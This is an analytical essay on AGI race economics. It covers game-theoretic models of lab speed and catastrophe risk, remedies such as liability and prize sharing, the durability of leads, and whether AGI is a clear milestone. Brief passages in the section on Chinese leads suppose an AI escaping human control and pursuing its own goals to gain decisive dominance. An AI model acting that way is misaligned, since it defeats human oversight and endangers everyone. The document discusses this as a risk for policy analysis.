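Each laboratory chooses its research share once, for the whole race. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three. If there is no catastrophe, half of the industry's value is a prize for one winner, and the three laboratories divide the other half equally. The winner therefore ends up with two thirds of the total and each loser with a sixth. A laboratory that arrives at time T wins with a probability proportional to

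e^(−κT)

Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so the race is not winner-take-all. A laboratory that arrives a year before two rivals that are tied with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

Three laboratories acting together would accept another month of delay whenever its value exceeded the discount rate r, which is 0.25% a month. A laboratory acting alone would also lose ground to its rivals. If N is the number of laboratories and w is the prize's share of the industry's value, a month of delay costs it a fraction of its expected payoff equal to

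r + κw(N − 1)/N

This comes to 0.25% + 2.5%, or 2.75%. But a laboratory that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard, and it ignores the benefit to the other two. It will therefore wait only if a month is worth three times as much, about 8.3%.

The table shows where the laboratories end up in this case and in three others.

| | Required value of a month | Compute for capability research | Length of race | Risk of catastrophe |
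|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race in which each laboratory counts the harm to the others | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race in which speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the research share that maximises the laboratories' joint payoff. It doesn't account for customers or for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

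Racing adds 69 percentage points to the risk, and Gan divides this gap between the contest for the prize and each laboratory's neglect of the harm to its rivals. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. But if the laboratories first take the harm to their rivals into account, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

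The order in which we remove the two causes matters because their effects multiply. Neglect of the other two laboratories triples the value a month must have before a laboratory will wait, from 0.25% to 0.75% without the contest and from 2.75% to 8.3% with it. Much of the danger therefore requires both causes, and we attribute that part to whichever cause we remove first.

### Where the numbers come from

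The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. They are judgments about a scenario rather than estimates from data. In the same example, there are three companies, and the risk is 40% under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assigns that 40% to a year-long pause at the start of the race and uses it to calculate how quickly safety research reduces the risk.

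Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half their compute into capability research, then chooses κ to make this an equilibrium. We can therefore use the model to calculate how strongly the prize would have to reward speed if competition produced an 18-month race, but not to predict whether competition would produce one.

The 69-month figure depends on compute doubling every six months throughout, however slowly the laboratories advance. By the end, each laboratory would have about 2,900 times its starting compute, so even 0.06% of its final compute would be more than it started with.

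If the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would lower the risk to 3.8%. Removing the contest first would then close 69% of the gap, and removing it second would close 20%, an average of 44%. The contest is therefore the main cause only when the danger is high.

In some cases, including when a full-speed race would last less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% research an equilibrium. The same total risk is then concentrated in fewer months, so longer exposure does more harm and delay is less valuable. In a nine-month race, a laboratory whose rivals stayed at 50% would do better either to slow almost to a halt or to race at the maximum of 95%. This limit is awkward because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months.

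The fit also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because discounting and ignoring rivals' losses would then alone push the laboratories past 50%, even without a contest. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, but those figures include futures without a full-speed race, so the risk during such a race should be higher. The other failures occur when a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49%, or when state hazard makes up more than about 79% of the total at full speed.

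A failed fit doesn't mean the laboratories would slow down. If κ stays at 0.075 and a full-speed race lasts nine or twelve months, the laboratories still put 95% of their compute into research and face a 77% to 79% risk. The number of laboratories also matters. In the main example, two laboratories would put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% risk, while four would put in 95% and face an 81% risk.

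### A common limit on research speed

A common limit removes both causes of the race. All the laboratories arrive together, so none loses ground by waiting, and whoever sets the limit counts the harm to all of them. However, much of the benefit depends on accepting a long delay. If the limit could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best such limit would leave a 47% risk.

One laboratory's restraint achieves far less than the common rule. If it alone cut its research share to 0.06%, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If one laboratory cut its share to 10%, the risk would fall to 68%, compared with 52% if all three did. Rivals might even respond to a small cut by speeding up. With three laboratories, they do so if the prize is less than three times what each laboratory receives regardless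 of who wins. In Gan's example, the prize is exactly three times that amount.

Gan concludes that a voluntary agreement would not last, because each laboratory could gain by speeding up again. But the laboratories in Gan's model can't respond when a rival breaks the agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, laboratories can respond by racing again, and that prospect is sometimes enough to keep them all from speeding up.

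The main weakness of a common limit is that a laboratory can secretly exceed it and gain a head start over rivals who comply. Reliable monitoring would help, but Tan expects it to calm a race only while neither side is close to deployment. Near the end, a state that can see its rival is about to finish may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. A limit agreed between companies could also conflict with competition law. Gan argues that regulators can distinguish agreements on research speed from agreements on prices, but does not show that an exemption would be harmless.

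### Sharing the prize

Sharing the prize lowers w, so getting ahead is worth less. If w falls from 50% to 25%, the winner gets half of the industry's value instead of two thirds, and the risk in Gan's example falls from 75% to 49%. If nothing depended on who won, the risk would be 12%.

Small concessions do less in Tan's preemption game. In the earlier example, where each state loses 200 in a catastrophe, the states deploy AGI once the prize reaches 12.5, while a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until it reached 112.5. Sharing the prize raises the level at which the states deploy.

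| Loser's share of the prize | Prize at which states deploy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 15.6 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 44.4% | 112.5 |

In general, the states wait as long as the planner would when the loser's share is

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

As before, π is the probability that AGI is safe (80% here), D is the harm a catastrophe would do to each state, and I is the cost of deployment (10). A worse catastrophe requires a more equal division. If D were 400, the loser would need 47%. If the loser received exactly half, neither state would pay to go first just to beat the other.

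Tan suggests a windfall clause under which the winner pays the loser. Its main weakness is the one Bova and colleagues acknowledged, that a powerful winner could break its promise to pay. The states Tan considers are also competing for military and political dominance, which is harder to divide than money.

### Making the developer liable

Liability adds a cost that falls only on the developer that deploys, so it doesn't cancel out as the shared catastrophe does in Tan's game. If the loser gets no share of the prize and the deploying state owes an extra L when its AGI proves unsafe, the threshold becomes

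(I + (1 − π)L)/π

Tan proves that this equals the planner's threshold when L = 2D, because the planner counts the loss to both states. In the example, a liability of 400 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 112.5.

At that point, each state still expects to lose 40 whether it leads or follows. Deployment no longer makes the two states worse off in total, because the expected liability payment goes to someone else, but a state may still deploy at a loss to itself. Sharing the prize removes this problem. If the loser gets 44.4% of the prize, both states break even at the same threshold.

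Nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deployment. A developer would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. In the formula, by contrast, the state pays only if its AGI is unsafe. If the state always lost its deposit after an uncertified deployment, a deposit of 80 would be enough to raise the threshold to 112.5 in the example. The remedy would depend heavily on the quality of the certificate, because a certified developer would pay nothing.

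Tan concedes that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller liability would still help. For example, a liability of 100 would raise the threshold to 37.5. Tan considers liability most useful against severe disasters that society would survive. Its main weakness is that a state expecting lasting dominance might accept losing the deposit.

Gan doesn't model liability directly, but the case in which each laboratory counts the harm to its rivals shows what a perfectly designed liability rule could do. The contest would remain and the risk would be 33%, compared with 12% if speed no longer affected who won. When the full-speed risk is 25%, the order reverses, and Gan's figures imply a risk of about 8% with such a rule and about 10% without the contest.

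Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that Tan's remedies need an outside authority that can force competitors to comply, and that no such authority exists above states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would help laboratories share compute and data, charge them for the danger their faster progress creates, and spend the money on safety research. But if much of that research also made AI more capable, the broker would speed up the race.

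### Publishing findings at once

The last remedy is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings as soon as it has them. In Gan's idealised version, all the laboratories then work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead and the contest ends. Each laboratory's research also brings everyone's arrival forward and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so each laboratory faces the same trade-off as the industry as a whole. The laboratories therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone setting a limit.

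This works only if laboratories publish their actual findings. A laboratory that announced only how far it had come, or how much it spent on safety, would keep its lead.

Real publication would fall short in several ways. A delay before release would give the publishing laboratory a head start, and any research it kept private would restore part of the contest. Most seriously, foreign rivals could use the findings too. Gan's model leaves out these rivals, so it doesn't show that publication by American laboratories would slow an international race.

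### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord therefore doesn't refer to a particular finish line.

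It asks each company for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The commitments are voluntary, or "morally binding" in the phrase Duball reports (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

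Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory would still have as much to gain from speed as before. The accord could still reduce the danger if audits led to more safety work. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk in the main example would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would also race faster, with the remaining 75% of their compute going to capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

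More productive safety research has a similar effect. If it worked 25% faster and the laboratories kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But greater safety makes speed more attractive, so the laboratories would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

The conclusion about speed follows largely from how Gan represents the accord. The model has no auditor who could delay a release and no board committee that could refuse to approve one. Audits could also support restraint by showing each company what its rivals are doing, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators could, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

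The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Such a law would make the audits compulsory, but each company would still choose its own speed.

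## Whether the first to arrive would stay ahead

Winning a race to AGI is worth most if the winner keeps its lead. Most of the models discussed so far assume that it does, by giving the winner a prize of fixed size. A real winner would have to stay ahead of rivals that were still developing their own systems, or use its lead before they caught up.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first full account of how the first project to arrive might stay ahead in *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Whether anyone gets one depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If it takes a week, a project six months ahead will finish before its nearest rival begins. If it takes decades, rivals have time to copy the leader,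 and several will probably reach superintelligence at about the same time.

### Self-improvement

Bostrom describes the speed of the takeoff as the effort that goes into improving an AI divided by its resistance to improvement. Once AI does most of the research, the effort grows with the AI's own capability, A. Suppose the two are proportional. The speed of progress then depends on resistance:

- If resistance stays constant, A grows at a rate of kA, which is exponential growth.
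- If resistance falls in proportion to 1/A, A grows at a rate of kA², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.
- If resistance rises in proportion to A², A grows at a rate of k/A, so returns diminish.

The table compares a leader with a follower that takes the same path three months later. In each case the leader starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year.

| Type of growth | Leader and follower now | After 12 months | After 21 months |
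|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.00 and 0.84 | 2.00 and 1.68 | 3.36 and 2.83 |
| Accelerating | 1.00 and 0.89 | 2.00 and 1.60 | 8.00 and 4.00 |
| Diminishing returns | 1.00 and 0.50 | 2.00 and 1.80 | 2.50 and 2.35 |

With exponential growth, the leader stays 19% ahead even as the absolute gap more than triples. If the growth rate itself rises, the leader's percentage lead grows from 12.5% to 100%. With diminishing returns, the follower narrows the gap.

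In all three cases, the follower reaches the leader's current level three months later. Self-improvement doesn't lengthen a lead in time if both sides improve in the same way, but it can make each month of lead a larger gap in capability. The accelerating formula gives infinite capability after 24 months, so growth would have to slow before then. If both sides faced the same limit, the follower would reach it three months after the leader. The leader would have a large advantage for a short time and would have to use it before the follower caught up.

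A lead in time grows if the leader moves faster, for instance because it has more computing power or keeps its best research AI to itself. Suppose two laboratories start with equal capability, but one progresses 20% more slowly at any given capability. With exponential growth, the slower one is nine months behind when the leader's capability has grown eightfold. With accelerating growth, it is only about five months behind, because the leader reaches that point sooner. But the leader is then 2.4 times as capable as its rival, compared with 1.5 times under exponential growth.

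Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This would fit accelerating growth, but it would also fit exponential growth that had moved to a higher rate, which would raise the leader's percentage advantage once and then hold it constant. In November, Amodei added that AI could not yet build its own successors without human involvement.

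Expert opinion does not settle the question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The paper also lists David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* among the best opposing arguments. Thorstad argues, among other things, that good ideas become harder to find, which in Bostrom's terms means that resistance would rise.

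The type of self-improvement also affects how easily a rival can take the gains. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could improve its own software, the quality of its chips, or the capacity to manufacture them. Software can probably improve fastest because it doesn't require new factories, but a spy can copy it quickly. A rival can't copy a chip factory that way, and building one takes years. A lead in software may therefore be the least secure of the three.

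### Force

A leader with a brief advantage could try to make it permanent by stopping its rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks, among others, for the fear that advanced AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Such AI might find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create a missile defence that nothing could get through.

Such an attack would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. At 99.9% per weapon, it is 82%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need 99.995% per weapon, and it could not rehearse the attack against the real arsenal. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence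 planned them. AI might also help a state hide and protect its weapons.

Cyberattacks on a rival's AI project would be less drastic, but they would have to keep succeeding. If each attack set the rival back six months and the leader could repeat it every six months, the rival would never arrive. But if the rival learned from each attack, so that each delay was half as long as the one before, the attacks would delay it by no more than a year in total.

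The leader must also be willing to use force. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own with help from spies in the American project. The American monopoly was not a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, although the American stockpile was small for much of that time.

Turning a model into military power takes time too. Suppose one country develops a model that can design and control better drones, and a rival develops an equally good one three months later. If each needs two years to build and deploy the drones, the first country has them three months earlier, but if the rival has more factories and needs only 18 months, it deploys first. Fearon and others make a similar point about the economy, where even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

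### Economic growth

A leader might also outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. For that to happen, AI would have to raise the leader's growth rate well above that of other countries, and those countries would have to remain unable to use similar AI for years.

Suppose the leading country produces a quarter of the world's output. AI raises its growth to 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows at 3%. The country's share of world output reaches half after 4.7 years and 90% after about 14 years. Now suppose the others get equally good AI after a delay and then also grow at 30%.

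| Delay before others catch up | Leader's final share of world output |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% |
| 2 years | 35% |
| 5 years | 52% |
| Never | Approaches 100% |

Once the two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays fixed, so the leader keeps the share it gained during the delay. A few months' lead therefore brings a lasting gain, but not dominance. Faster growth would shorten the time needed for dominance, if it could overcome physical limits on resources. Trade would probably reduce the leader's gain, since other countries could raise their own output by buying its products and services.

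### How rivals catch up

Rivals can learn from a leader's published work, hire its staff, or steal its models and methods. Theft can immediately erase a lead of any size. In the accelerating example, a follower that copied the leader's AI after 21 months would go from 4 to 8 in a day. It would still need enough computing power to run the stolen model and continue the research, so theft helps well-equipped rivals most. Rendall and colleagues cite Helen Toner, among other analysts, for the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

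Developers can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. People disagree about how much Chinese companies depend on this. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the commentator 佘 (2026) notes that Chinese developers released few strong models for two months after American companies tightened their defences against distillation, and that some people took this as proof that the Chinese models depended on it. In October, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the best American models. 佘 takes this as a counterexample. The release suggests that Moonshot can make progress with less access to American models, but Moonshot may have used answers it had collected earlier.

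A rival that can't catch up may try to stop the leader instead. States that feared being overtaken have started preventive wars. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks might not destroy an AI programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a conflict to begin.

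A rival is more likely to take preventive action the more it expects the leader to gain. A country that convinced others it was about to achieve permanent dominance would give them the strongest reason to attack before it succeeded. A leader could try to hide its progress, but it would have to keep out spies.

### How large leads are at the end of 2026

No laboratory had a long public lead over its main competitors in October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 all scored 53. The lead had changed hands repeatedly that autumn as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released new models.

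Open-weight models allow a comparison over a longer period. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, noted when each major open-weight model's weights became public and looked for the first public proprietary model that had scored at least as high.

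| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open model. By December 3, 93 days had passed since Claude Fable 5.1 reached the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. The new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag also depends on which date counts as the open model's release. It was only 52 days when Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 days before it published the weights.

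Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable tasks.

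These figures show that rivals have usually matched the abilities of a public model within a year. They say much less about who would reach AGI first, since, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The actual lead is

public lag + leader's time in private − follower's time in private

If the leader used its model internally for four months before release and the follower did so for one month, a three-month gap between their releases would mean an actual lead of six months. If both waited equally long, the gap would equal the actual lead. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, rivals would lose a source of training data and outsiders could no longer measure its lead.

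Past lags also date from a period when people did most of the research. If AI takes over that work, progress may be limited more by computing power than by talent, and the American lead in computing power is much larger. The Decoder reports an estimate, cited in a policy paper by Anthropic, that the Chinese company Huawei would have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Under Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a laboratory with 4% of its rival's compute would move at a fifth of its rival's speed. Chinese laboratories have kept much closer than that. The 4% understates their computing power because they also use Nvidia chips, but their record suggests that copying and efficient methods have made up for part of the shortage.

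Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. If that is right, the number of months by which China's public models trail American ones may be a poor guide to a later race in which each side's AI needs vast computing power to improve itself.

### Would a Chinese lead mean domination?

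US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead in AI (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). Amodei agreed that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, in the same essay where he called for slower development. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), his reasons were that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would take alignment risks that American companies were working to prevent, and that even if nothing went wrong, those projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. Amodei therefore argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

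Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei doesn't demonstrate his claim that a lead would become domination. One country might have the best model while another had better robots or used AI in more of its factories. A lead matters militarily if it lasts beyond the next model release and lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling its weapons with cyberattacks. A country with a high benchmark score still needs minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains to build drones.

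This objection is convincing for a lead of a few months under conditions like today's. It is weaker if AI can rapidly improve itself, because three months could then make one side's AI several times as capable as the other's. Amodei could also reply that such an AI would help design the factories and run the supply chains. But he would need evidence that AI can speed up physical production enough to matter before a rival catches up, and Bauschard is right that a lead in models alone doesn't guarantee military domination.

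Bauschard also questions whether the winner would control its own AI, as do Rendall and colleagues. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, yet his argument about China assumes that it would obey the Chinese government. If a superintelligence pursued its own goals, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the country that built it would lose along with everyone else. The two claims are compatible, since China could either lose control of its AI or keep it, but the military danger arises only if China keeps control.

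A larger American lead would give the United States more time for safety work, but it could also make China more likely to intervene. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so a country that races to avoid losing to China could prompt it to race too.

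Amodei is fairly optimistic about the American position. In January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would probably fall within those years. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), refers to a "sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race that only one can win. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the new essay as holding that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

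In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that the lead is much too short. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe requires many years of slower development, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Even modest precautions could use up a short lead. Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These median estimates have wide uncertainty and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

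If the American lead were 93 days, the gap by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed in December, the first delay would use up about two thirds of it and the second would exceed it. If the lead were a year or more, because of unreleased models or China's shortage of chips, the United States could absorb both delays.

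## Whether there is one line to cross, and whether anyone could see it

Comparing a lead in months with a delay in months makes sense only if both sides are racing toward the same point. Finish-line models assume that payoffs jump at some level of capability, that this level is the same for every racer, and that racers know where it is. Each assumption can fail on its own. If payoffs rise smoothly, rivals compete for position indefinitely. If each racer has a different line, no single gap shows who is winning. If the line exists but nobody knows where, racers act on their guesses about where it is.

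### Rival definitions of AGI

People most often name AGI as the line, but they have never agreed on what it is. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to make coffee in a stranger's home. A chatbot can discuss Shakespeare but cannot make coffee, so two racers using these tests could disagree about whether the race was over.

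Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, sort the definitions into three kinds and find a flaw in each:

- Some concern AI's effect on the world. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But that depends on what society lets AI do. However capable a system is, it can't replace a medical researcher if nobody allows it to run large trials on people.
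- Others concern a system's internals, such as whether it understands cause and effect. Researchers can't observe these directly, and systems keep passing the tests meant to stand in for them.
- Most concern performance on benchmarks. Developers can improve their scores without making the system much more useful.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) add in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that researchers dispute the two ideas that make up the concept of AGI, intelligence and generality.

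One contract did turn AGI into a real finish line. According to the newsletter essay *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI's board declare that it had achieved AGI, which would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, which both could recognise when it came.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that nothing in particular would happen when a company reached AGI. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, because nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion and the bomb immediately changed world politics. They expect AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediately transformative. Businesses would still need decades to build products, train staff and reorganise around it, as they did with electricity and computers. A capable system also wouldn't automatically be powerful, since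 people decide how much it may do without supervision. We could therefore identify AGI only afterwards, from its effects.

Even if "AGI" is a vague term, AI that could take over its own development might still bring a sharp change. The argument about slow adoption is also weaker in that case, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such self-improvement could have sudden effects, and they recommend early warning systems for it. They also point out that AGI could arrive long before self-improvement or long after it.

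### Milestones defined by function

The AI Futures Project avoids some of these difficulties because it defines milestones by what AI would let a company do. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), an Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, which the forecasters treat as AGI, is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

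A company could test for an Automated Coder by asking what it would give up to keep its AI. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. In that survey of 101 people, the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. At the Automated Coder milestone, a company would give up 100% of its software engineers to keep its AI. The survey question was hypothetical and covered whole research teams, but it shows that progress toward this kind of line can be measured by degree. It is harder to say what would count as reaching the later milestone, because that requires comparing AI with the best people in nearly every field, including on work that has no agreed scoring method.

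The forecasters originally located the Automated Coder by time horizon, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. They now doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to it. Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If uplift is u today, is U at the milestone, and u − 1 doubles every T months, the wait in months is

T × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

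Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated in August 2026 that u was 2, T was 5 and U was 20, which gives 21 months. The table changes one estimate at a time, using other figures from the update.

| Change to the estimates | Months until Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift at the milestone is 32, not 20 | 25 |
| u − 1 doubles every 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 |
| Uplift today is 4, not 2 | 13 |
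| Uplift today is 1.04, not 2 | 44 |

The figure of 4 is an average from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Moving the line changes the wait by only four months, while the uncertainty about today's uplift changes it by more than two years. Developers in this race would know less about their own progress than about where the line is. Most finish-line models assume that players at least know their own progress.

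### How gradual progress could have a sudden effect

Full automation of AI research is the best candidate for a line because feedback could turn steady progress in AI into an abrupt change in the speed of research. Suppose AI does a share f of the work 50 times as fast as people, who do the rest at their usual speed. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/50)

| Share of work AI does | Speed of research |
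|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 8.5 |
| 95% | 14.5 |
| 99% | 33.6 |
| 100% | 50 |

Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed, but automating the last 5% more than triples it. Faster research also brings the remaining automation sooner, so the last stretch, where speed rises most, would take the least time. A company that reached that stretch first might pull away from a rival whose AI was only slightly worse.

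The same formula shows what could prevent this. If a fifth of the time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, automating everything else speeds up research by a factor of only 4.6. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) notes that the tasks AI can't do will take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and that computing power may become more of a constraint. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the slow collection of data from people and the real world, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas.

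METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

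A doubling of research speed is evidence of feedback, but not yet of a jump. In the formula, speed doubles when AI does half the work, and at that point the curve is still rising gently. Whether it ever becomes steep depends on the last tasks to be automated. METR's evidence is least informative about those tasks because it comes mainly from tasks with clear answers.

### Uneven abilities

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) suggests that AI's abilities don't rise together, which makes it hard for a single level of capability to describe how close AI is to automating research. In October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. But from August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time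 at monitoring training runs for problems and only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure ability alone.

Even a modest milestone is hard to recognise when performance is this uneven. In September, OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own November figures, agents working alone still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours. Both can be true because an intern may have help and need not succeed every time. But a rival who required unaided and reliable work would say that OpenAI hadn't reached the milestone.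 OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, leaves similar room for dispute.

Defenders of a line can reply that even if AI progresses unevenly on tasks, its ability to complete whole projects could still change suddenly. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks, the agents get only one attempt at each, and all ten have to succeed. If the agents succeed at 50% of tasks, they complete 0.1% of projects. At 90% they complete 35%, and at 99% they complete 90%, so most of the gain comes after they can already do 90% of tasks.

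However, a company can assign a person to the tasks AI often fails. If agents succeed 99% of the time at each of nine tasks and 25% of the time at the tenth, they complete 23% of projects alone. If a person reliably does the tenth task, the success rate rises to 91%. The company gets most of the benefit before full automation, so it gains less from crossing the line. Full automation would still save the time spent waiting for that person, which matters a great deal if AI does everything else in minutes.

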